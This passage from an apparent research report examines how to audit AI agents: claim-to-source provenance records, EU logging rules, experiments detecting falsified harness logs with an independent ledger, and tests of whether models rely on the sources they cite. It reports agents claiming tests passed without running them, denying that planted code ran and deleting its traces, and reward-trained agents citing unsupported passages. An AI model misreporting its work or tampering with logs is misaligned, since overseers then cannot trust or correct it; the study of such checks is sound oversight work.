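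If the newspaper corrected its article, the consultancy could use the forward search to list every memo whose writing step had received the article. The article could have affected any of these memos, though it may have affected none. Another query retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision", but the result is the model's response, which is its own account of its reasoning.

Rasheed and colleagues want research agents to link individual claims to evidence. They propose a graph with nodes for sources, reasoning steps and claims. A source node holds an address, an excerpt and a time, while a claim node holds the statement and its position in the report. Each link states a relation, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a "supports" link carries a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim. They define four measures on this graph:

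- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that have a complete path back to their sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations whose support score is above a chosen threshold.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of actual conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

In a worked example, a report contains three claims but only one has a valid path to a source, so coverage is 0.33. Adding explicit reasoning steps raises coverage to 1.0. The example explains the measures but doesn't test them.

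Contradiction transparency is hard to calculate because someone must first find every conflict among the sources. Rasheed and colleagues describe soundness as a matter of formal proof, but the scores in their example come from software that estimates whether one text implies another, and those estimates can be wrong. If the model fills in the reasoning nodes, those nodes have the same weakness as the model's other accounts of itself.

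### A full record for the closing date

The record below combines these proposals with the custody and production records that the memo already needed. The values are invented, and the hashes have four characters for readability.

| Field | Value | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "the subsidy closes on 30 June 2027", paragraph 2 of the memo | Model (wording), harness (position) |
| Memo hash | 77c4 | Harness, and separately the mail gateway |
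| Source | The agency's subsidy page, fetched at 10:42:07 UTC on 3 November 2026, cached copy | Fetching tool |
| Snapshot hash | e19b | Harness |
| Passage location | Characters 1,204 to 1,238: "Applications close on 30 June 2027." | Model proposes, harness checks |
| Tool-call identifier | Run 83, call 2 | Harness |
| Model version | The model's name, version and settings | Vendor and harness |
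| Context hash | 4d02, covering everything the model received when it wrote the sentence | Harness |
| Other sources in the context with this date | Newspaper article, hash b5f3 | Harness |
| Stated relation | The passage supports the claim, as a close paraphrase | Model |
| Review of the relation | Confirmed on 4 November 2026 | Employee |
| Reliance on the passage | Not tested | Nobody |

Ordinary software can check that a cited passage appears in what the agent read. *TRACER* (2026) requires the agent to supply, for each sentence, the tool call and an excerpt that matches the tool's output character for character. The agent must also label how the sentence relates to its source, using one of four relations that include quotation, compression and inference. The tools in *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) check that a read action returned each sentence the agent cites. These checks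 catch invented quotations and sources that the agent never opened, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

A character range works well for prose but poorly for a table of closing dates. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording the table, row, column and headings instead. It also separates the version of a source from the version of the software that extracted text from it. The source version changes when the agency edits its page, but the extracted text may also change when the consultancy upgrades its fetching tool, even if the page stays the same.

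The last column matters because the writers knew different things. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe their company's research assistant, which labels each link between a step and a file by where the application got the information. A link is "observed" if the application detected it, "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have caused the same change, and "declared" if its only source is the model's statement. The application never upgrades a declared link. Under this scheme, the fetch of the agency's page is observed and the stated relation is declared. The employee's confirmation should go in a separate field so that it doesn't overwrite the model's entry.

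The assistant has no tool for writing to this log, which makes it harder for a model to cover an error with a false entry. However, the harness itself keeps the log, so the log has no second writer. Most of the subsidy record has no second writer either. A client who distrusts the consultancy would need to get the gateway's hash of the memo from an outside mail provider and a copy of the agency's page from someone else.

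### What laws and standards require

No rule now in force requires a record like this for the memo. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty, but its logging rules cover only high-risk systems. A consultancy's research agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that helped a public authority decide who receives essential benefits could be.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and overseeing its operation. As adopted in 2024, the Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a harness could arguably comply by recording that it fetched a page at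 10:42, without keeping the page.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws may change the period. If these duties covered the memo, the minimum period would end on 3 May 2027. A client who relied on the date in the memo and applied in June could discover the problem after the consultancy had lawfully deleted its log.

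An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Several standards and guidance documents would fill in details. The table gives the latest status available for each.

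| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft, at its current stage since 28 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard on logging | Under approval on 29 September 2026 |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
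| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Security risks of agents | Published December 2025 |
| IETF AIMS | Identity and permissions of agents | Working-group draft, September 2026 |

The European standard could matter most to firms subject to the Act. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Zhao and colleagues found that none of the guidance they examined specifies which records would settle a particular claim, but they could not read the text of ISO/IEC 24970 or prEN 18229-1.

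The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits its documentation draft to datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later. Its templates therefore have no field for an approval step or for the rules that determine whether a tool call goes ahead.

AIMS, short for Agent Identity Management System, is more specific about logs. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set out the July version, which the IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted and replaced with its own draft. At a minimum, an audit log must record:

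- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on whether to allow it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of permission or other remedy, and its cause

Kasselman and colleagues also state that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". This distinction decides state C of the email case.

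Zhao and colleagues point out that the AIMS list includes the action but omits its arguments, such as the recipient. A log could therefore comply with AIMS by recording that the agent had permission to send an email, without recording who received it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, asks firms to log these arguments. For the subsidy record, AIMS would cover the tool call and the time, but not the snapshot, the passage or the stated relation.

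In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) rated AIMS only a partial solution in April, when its security sections were still unfinished. The July version of AIMS completes them mainly by referring to the security sections of the standards it builds on. AIMS also creates no legal duty, because it is an IETF draft.

### Storage, privacy and reviewers' time

The full context takes up the most space, because the harness sends much of it to the model again at every step. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 words, saving the whole context at every step means storing about 10 million words. Saving each item once, along with a list of hashes identifying what the model received at each step, means storing 200,000 words plus the lists.

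Some loggers save space by shortening entries. The logger Brueckner and colleagues describe stores only a preview of tool arguments above 4 kilobytes, and doesn't hash files larger than 512 megabytes. It marks the affected steps, so an overseer can see that something is missing. But 4 kilobytes is roughly 700 words, so a memo sent in the body of an email could easily exceed the limit, and the log would contain only part of the advice.

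A fuller record also exposes more personal and confidential information. The context for the memo might include the client's finances, and a mail gateway could hold a second copy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the March claim, the gateway needs only the attachment's hash. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an identifier or hash of an access token, since anyone who found the full token in a log might be able to use it. But hashes can't replace the agency's page or the client's instruction if someone may later need to read them.

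Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection that claim-level graphs add too much overhead by arguing that automated checks take milliseconds and save laborious manual work. The studies they cite concern graphs that help agents complete tasks or retrieve information, so they provide little evidence about the overhead of keeping records for an audit. The proposed standard requires that verifying a claim take far less effort than generating it. That target becomes harder to meet as generation takes less effort, even if the reviewer's job stays the same. For the consultancy, it is more useful to compare the effort of verification with the time an employee would need to research the closing date from scratch.

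Reviewers also can't give every item the same attention. At three minutes per claim, a memo with 40 claims takes two hours to check. Zhao and colleagues warn that asking a person to approve every action separately may lead them to approve automatically. They prefer one approval for a clearly defined batch.

A firm could instead record the evidence for every claim and review a sample, a method the chapter doesn't cover. If a reviewer checks 20 of 400 claims and finds one without support, the statement that every claim has support is false. Finding none wouldn't prove the statement, but it could support a weaker one about the error rate if the sample was random and the list of 400 was complete.

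## Experiments on whether outsiders can check an agent's log

The proofs by Zhao and colleagues establish when an overseer needs records from an independent writer, but not how often agent logs are wrong in practice or whether comparing two accounts of a run would reveal the errors. Dai and colleagues investigated both questions in the *Hearsay* study, which they released in September 2026 and extended in November. They named it after the courtroom rule because a log written only by the harness is the harness's own account of what it did.

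The researchers ran five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on fourteen tasks that each required the agent to fix a fault in a program. Eight tasks recreate failures from production incidents with synthetic data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a limit of seven minutes. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, the next 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and another 84 used GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

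### What sixteen agent frameworks keep

The team also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five in the experiment, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote the log. The other thirteen kept no such log. On a stricter scale that covers only the main session record, fourteen frameworks either kept no lasting record or rewrote or deleted theirs in normal operation.

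A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor repeated the work, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, and also found no record that an outsider could check. Two people re-judged a sample from other parts of the audit and agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 items, just short of the team's 80% target. No person re-judged the main finding, so it depends on the two models' reading of the code.

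The audit also excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects had been almost inactive for a year. A firm could add its own gateway around any of these frameworks, so the finding concerns what an overseer gets by default.

A framework's log may also lack the facts that an investigator needs. For *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) built 64 synthetic cases by damaging the records of an agent's decision in controlled ways. In 75% of the cases, checks that only looked at whether a trace existed overstated what the records could establish. A scorer that examined each property separately, such as who acted and under what authority, never overstated the evidence, but its average accuracy was only 56%.

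### A valid hash chain on a false log

Dai and colleagues had aider keep a hash chain over its own log, then modified the harness so that it falsified the log during the run. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed, although the model had never produced that statement. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

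This is expected from how hash chains work, but it matters for grading logs. Zhao and colleagues refine the integrity scale in *Auditable Agents* (2026), which runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs. A harness that signs its own entries could reach the top of that scale even if those entries are false.

### What readers learn from a log

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro acted as examiners. For each run, an examiner received the harness's log and two items from outside the harness: the output of the failing test before the run and a list of the code changes at the end. The examiner had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault, and quote the passages that supported its answers.

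A mechanical rule then located each quoted passage and labelled it by author. A passage counted as corroborated unless the agent wrote it. In one log, a tool's output reporting that a test file was unchanged counted as corroborated, but the agent's next message, "All checks pass", did not. This standard is lenient, because the harness also recorded the tool output. Five people who judged a sample of 100 citations agreed with the rule on 82.

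The examiners labelled their own citations too, without knowing the rule's verdicts.

| Examiner | Runs in which it named the fault | Citations corroborated, by the rule | Citations corroborated, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% |

The examiners overrated their evidence by 18, 55 and 46 points. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap on them would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. An examiner's claim that independent evidence supports its conclusion is therefore unreliable.

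The logs clearly helped examiners diagnose faults, since no examiner named the fault in more than 17% of runs when it had only the final code. Five people each read one log per task, and by majority vote they named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks. The models' scores may be somewhat high. Three models graded the answers, and when people re-graded 25 of the log-based answers, they accepted 12, while the grader models had accepted 18.

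Only 16 to 22% of the citations pointed to something written outside the harness, largely because the experiment was designed with only two such items available. Those items showed what the fault was and how the code ended up, but the examiners had to rely on the harness's own records for everything in between.

### Detecting altered logs

For the next test, a script copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy. It removed an entry, rewrote one (such as changing a failed test to a passed one), or added one for an event that never happened. The researchers fixed the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered logs side by side, could no longer reliably pick the altered one. DeepSeek still picked it 61% of the time, slightly but significantly better than guessing.

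Each examiner then judged the altered and unaltered copies in separate sessions. Twenty people did the same. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Fabrications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
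| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini had a high detection rate but also raised many false alarms. If 50 logs in 1,000 had been altered, Gemini would, at these rates, flag about 43 of them along with nearly 400 honest logs, so only one flag in ten would be right. Claude's flags would be more manageable, at about 24 altered logs and 49 honest ones, but it would miss half of the alterations. DeepSeek flagged logs with an omission hardly more often than it flagged unaltered logs.

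The team also asked Claude and DeepSeek whether the logs from the modified aider were faithful. Neither model could recognise when a reply had been left out. Claude judged unfaithful 7 of the 14 logs that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek did the same for 8 of the 14 and for 11 of 14 honest logs. Claude did suspect the invented statement about the tests in all 14 logs, because they contained no output from such a test. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the statement every time as the agent's own report.

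### A second writer on both sides of the harness

Any harness has to exchange text with a model and carry out actions on a computer. Dai and colleagues added a separate recorder for each. A proxy, software that all the model's traffic passes through, records every request and reply. A monitor records every program that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger outside the harness's control, which uses a hash chain and timestamps from a public service.

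Software then compares the two accounts in three steps:

1. It splits the harness's log into units, each of which is one message from the model, one set of tool-call arguments or one tool output.
2. It looks for each unit of the ledger in the log. A unit that the log lacks is an omission.
3. It looks for each unit of the log in the ledger. A unit that the ledger lacks is a fabrication or a rewrite.

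Checking in only one direction would miss either omissions from the log or fabrications in it. In the memo case, the first direction, checking whether everything sent to the model appears in the log, would reveal a newspaper article that the harness had sent but not logged.

Some differences have harmless causes. A harness may add its own notices, and the output of the last tool call often isn't returned to the model because the run has ended. The comparison therefore needs a list of exemptions for each log format. Too few exemptions cause false alarms, and too many could let real alterations go undetected.

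### How many alterations the comparison found

The comparison caught all 28 of the logs that aider had falsified as it ran. It also found 98 alterations in the 115 altered logs from the Claude runs, but that test favoured the method because the researchers had developed their rules on those logs and let the software consult the original copies. The later tests gave the software one log at a time, as an overseer would receive it.

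| Runs | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37, 4 or 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek runs have three false-alarm figures because the researchers added exemptions after reading those logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the software wrongly flagged 37 logs, mostly because of final tool outputs that the model never received. Extending the exemption for such outputs to two more formats reduced the number to 4, and amending the rule for aider reduced it to 1. A firm applying the method to a new log format should probably expect a result closer to the first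 figure until it tunes its rules.

The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The software raised no false alarms in 84 logs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5% at 95% confidence. It also flagged all 199 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task, so the rules were not too loose to flag anything.

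The omission count for opencode in the last row is corrected. The scoring script chosen in advance counted only 3 of the 8 omissions because it could not decode the harness's database export.

In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules tried to add a false entry to each of 100 logs without being detected. The original check caught 65 of the false entries, and a revised version caught all 50 in the second round.

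The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed to hold only slightly more data than the logs, but the prototype stored 2.8 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step.

### Faults in ordinary logs

The comparison also found a logging fault that the researchers had not planted. An unmodified SWE-agent running GPT-5.5 left 37 of 412 tool calls out of its logs, in 19 of 28 runs. The harness accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This explains 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 contained an argument that the harness rejects, and the researchers could not explain the last two.

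At least 35 of the missing calls were thus attempts that the harness had refused. An overseer relying on the log may therefore miss little of what the agent did to the files, but could be badly misled about what it tried to do. For example, if a research agent first asked to email the memo to the wrong client and the harness refused for a technical reason, such a log would contain only the second, correct request.

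The team found that 33 of the 365 unaltered logs from all three sets of runs would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. Most harnesses therefore kept accurate logs most of the time, but a reader could not tell from an individual log whether it was misleading.

Logs can also gain entries by accident. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 public logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) of agents changing flight reservations for a simulated customer. To score a run, the grading software carries out the correct actions in the same simulated environment as the agent. The environment adds every action to one list, including the grading software's, and HAL stored that list as the agent's actions.

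Liu compared the lists with the tool calls in the raw logs and found that 68% of the lists included the grader's actions. In 58 cases the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list contained the complete correct sequence. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error on their own archive and published a warning in October, but left the archived files unchanged.

### When the model receives false information too

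The proxy records what the harness sends to the model, but the harness may send false information. To test this, Dai and colleagues modified mini-SWE-agent so that it changed a failing test's output to a pass before the output reached the model or the log. The log and the proxy's record then both contained the false output, so they matched.

The monitor on the environment side caught the deception through exit codes, which programs return to the operating system when they finish. A test program returns different codes for success and failure. In 11 of 14 runs, there was a failing result for the modified harness to change, and the exit codes contradicted the log in all 11. The monitor raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

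Giving a reader the ledger did not work as well as this comparison. In two of the runs, the agent did not fix the fault. Claude recognised this from the log alone, but when also given the ledger, it concluded that the fault had been fixed. The ledger presumably made the false test result look better supported.

An exit code shows that a test failed, but not what its output contained. If a harness changed "31 March" to "30 June" in the text of the agency's page before passing it to the model, the fetching program would still exit normally. An outsider would need a separate copy of the page, such as the consultancy's browser capture, to catch the change.

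A witness on the environment side also helps when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A tool call passes through several layers of software before a program carries it out, and some layers change it, for example by dropping quotation marks or truncating a long command. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 47,828 commands that coding agents had issued for six developers at one company, all on Windows. They sent each command to a stand-in program that reported what arrived without executing it.

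About a quarter of the commands contained text that these layers could alter. Of those, 10.0% arrived changed, which is 2.5% of all the commands. When Claude Code's command tool altered the backslashes in a command, the wrong action ran without any reported error 81% of the time. Neither the log nor a record of the model's traffic would reveal the change, because both would contain the command as the model wrote it. The problem depends heavily on the set-up. On Linux, every command that a harness passed to the shell as a single argument arrived intact.

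Independent monitoring can also contradict an agent's final report. In trials described in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents could accidentally run planted code in place of a software library. Three of the thirteen final reports that mentioned the security problem denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. In two other trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the file the planted code had left behind, so anyone inspecting the workspace afterwards would have missed it.

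A monitor can also miss some of an agent's actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), software that watched only shell commands missed the agents' use of built-in tools for reading and editing files. The researchers added the agent's official event stream and took hashed snapshots of the files before and after each run. However, the event stream comes from the agent's own software, and the snapshots show changes to files but not which files an agent only read.

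### Trusting whoever keeps the ledger

The method assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or bypass it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by blocking all network access except through the proxy and by giving the harness and the second writer separate database accounts. No harness made an outside connection in any of the 84 runs.

These measures protect the ledger from the harness, but not from the person who runs both. The consultancy could delete the newspaper article from both its log and its ledger. A client would then need a copy that the consultancy doesn't hold, and the model's provider may have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy was identical to the ledger's, and repeating the comparison with the provider's copies gave the same findings.

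This safeguard has limits. The team checked only one provider and collected its copies within 24 hours. In the later runs with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all 426 matched. The copies also cover only the model's traffic, not the programs and files on the operator's computer. If the provider keeps no copies, the client has to trust whoever keeps the ledger.

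The experiments also covered only short coding tasks, in a sandbox that one team built and operated. A script made a single change to each altered log, and a dishonest firm might make quite different changes. Office agents do more of their work through other companies' services, which a monitor on the firm's own computer can't observe. In the memo case, the monitor could record that the harness contacted the mail service, but not what the service delivered. The email was also the last tool call, so its result might never return to the model or pass through the proxy. An outsider would still need the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

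### Checks that need no second writer

An overseer can check some tool calls by repeating them. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), researchers rebuilt the input files that agents had given to a simulation program and reran the same version of it. Of 5,009 stored reports, 4,971 matched the new output exactly, and the rest differed only in the order of their lines. This confirms that the logs recorded the simulator's output correctly. The method works only if the tool gives the same output each time and the inputs survive, so it can't be used to check the agency's page.

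An investigator can also look for traces the software left on the computer. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, compared copies of a disk from before and after each action of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. They recovered settings, memory files, schedules and messages, and found that the agent's session transcripts were the richest source. Most of these files come from the same software, so agreement among them is weak corroboration. The reasoning in *Hearsay* would call for the same caution about the two-way check in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026). That check compares a log of approved actions with the changes observed in a set of files, but the software that runs the agent supplies both lists.

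Even a log with a single writer can expose an agent's false statement, as long as the log is complete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions, none of which ran a test. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but its log contained only lookup commands. If the harness had failed to log the test run or the pull request, a true report would have looked just as unsupported.

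## Experiments on whether models use the sources they cite

A second writer can establish which texts reached the model, but not which of them the model used. To investigate this, researchers have changed the context slightly, rerun the model and checked whether the citation changed.

### How support and reliance come apart

Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a model post-rationalises, it searches for a source superficially, such as by finding a passage that contains the same words as its answer. The citation is then correct only if the passage also states the fact. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife.

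A model can also misread a page it relies on. If the agency's page said that the scheme opened on 1 October 2026 and would run for eight months, a model could miscount and write that the scheme closes on 30 June 2027, which the page contradicts.

Some systems write an answer first and then search for sources, so their citations are unfaithful by design. When a model writes the answer and the citation together, researchers have to test whether the citation is faithful. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If researchers alter the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or find another basis for it. If they add irrelevant material to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

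### The first planting experiment

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, using five retrieved passages for each. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. They checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

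It did so in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random. The rate was 55% for documents that the first answer had cited for something else, and 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but never cited.

The last figure is the share of planted documents that the model cited in the setting with the highest rate, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that may be unfaithful. It apparently counts only reruns in which the original phrase came back, which happened in 63 to 70% of reruns. If so, the experiment shows the model citing the planted document for the same phrase in at most about 40% of all reruns in that setting. The experiment can't show how many of Command R+'s everyday citations are unfaithful, because the documents behind them contain no planted phrases.

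### A second version with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment in September on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their main test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A script takes four consecutive words from one of the sentences, choosing the four with the most characters, and appends them to a passage that the answer didn't cite.
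3. The model answers again, with the same prompt and the altered passage.
4. The script finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from the article on Ledger. Passage 4 summarised an episode of a Batman series and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the context.

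The new element is a control, which measures how often the model cites the passage when the planted words are absent. The researchers subtract this from the rate with the planted words:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

Attr is the rate attributable to the planting, and each P is the share of sentences that cite the chosen passage under that condition.

In the main test, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original context exactly, and the software always picks the model's most probable next word, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and produces longer answers. The results don't show which difference explains RAGTruth's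 lower rate, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a rate from one dataset as a property of the model.

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. This fits two of the three datasets, but all three combined give 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight.

The two studies used different models and methods, so the much lower rates don't mean that citations have become more faithful since 2024. Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun, including those in which the planted words did not reappear. They also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the original source, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

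### Why a rate of 79 to 90% disappeared

In another variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. If they counted any citation of that passage in the new answer, the rate was 79% to 90%, which looks like strong evidence of post-rationalisation.

The control rate, however, was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited without the planted words. Planting the words reduced the citation rate by 10 to 21 points across the four datasets. On Natural Questions, it fell from 69 of 69 cases to 58 of 69.

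When the researchers counted only citations on the matching sentence, planting had an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The correction doesn't necessarily invalidate the 55% figure from the earlier experiment, because Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the planted phrase itself. However, they reported no control run.

### Agents trained to give correct answers

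Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many questions, software compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. Because this comparison doesn't check citations, an agent can earn the full reward with a misplaced citation.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other teams had trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. R-Search was also rewarded for steps of its search, but none of the three was rewarded for citations. The table gives the attributable rates from the main test.

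| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was measurably more faithful than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth.

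The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. Training could therefore have roughly halved the rate, from 14% to about 7%, without the study establishing it. On RAGTruth, the base rate was only 2.9%, so it could not have fallen by seven points. The intervals there are narrower, and for Search-R1 and ReSearch they extend to an improvement of less than one point. The paper's statement that training on correct answers "teaches it nothing about citing honestly" is too strong for the other datasets.

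The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents had extra training on retrieval tasks and the base model did not. The models also differed in which questions they answered. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. The researchers had switched off searching to keep the evidence the same for every model, and Search-R1 may have replied this way when it would normally have searched again.

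### What a moved citation proves

A model whose citation moves may still have used the source it cited first. In the Ledger example, the model may have read the answer in passage 1 both times and then attached the wrong number the second time. In that case, only the second citation would be unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

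Khan and Bhuyan also raise the possibility that the model cites passage 4 in a clumsy attempt to follow the prompt, which tells it to answer only from the passages. After the planting, passage 4 does contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked flagged cases by hand, which would help show how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so some of the effect may come from the words' position.

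An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the source either. A model could recall Ledger from training, match his name to the most relevant article and keep citing that article even when the copied words are planted in another one. The rates measure how often a few copied words can redirect a citation, so they are neither a minimum nor a maximum for unfaithful citations. Such redirection is still a good reason not to treat a citation as a record of where an answer came from.

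van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the decision depended heavily on an internal signal that the country's name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors.

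This result is consistent with shallow matching and suggests that the model may choose a citation separately from producing the answer. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They studied one small model with one document at a time. They also argue that inputs and outputs alone can't reveal whether a citation is faithful, because a model can write the same text whether or not it is. This is true of a single output, but systematically changing the input can still provide evidence of what a model relies on.

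### The same rewards when agents do their own searching

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained medical agents that ran their own searches. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on example searches in which the evidence supported the claims. They then trained it further, either rewarding correctness alone or rewarding a correct answer only if every claim cited a passage that supported it.

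| Training | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported | Accuracy lost with irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 8.4 points |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 5.2 points |
| Reward that also required support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 16.6 points |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with passages from other questions. The agent trained only on correct answers lost the least accuracy, which suggests it was answering largely from memory. The normal scores appear to come from larger test sets than the scores with replaced passages, so the losses are approximate, but this mismatch can't explain a gap as large as that between 5 and 17 points. A model twice the size showed the same rise in unsupported claims, from 15.2% to 30.5%.

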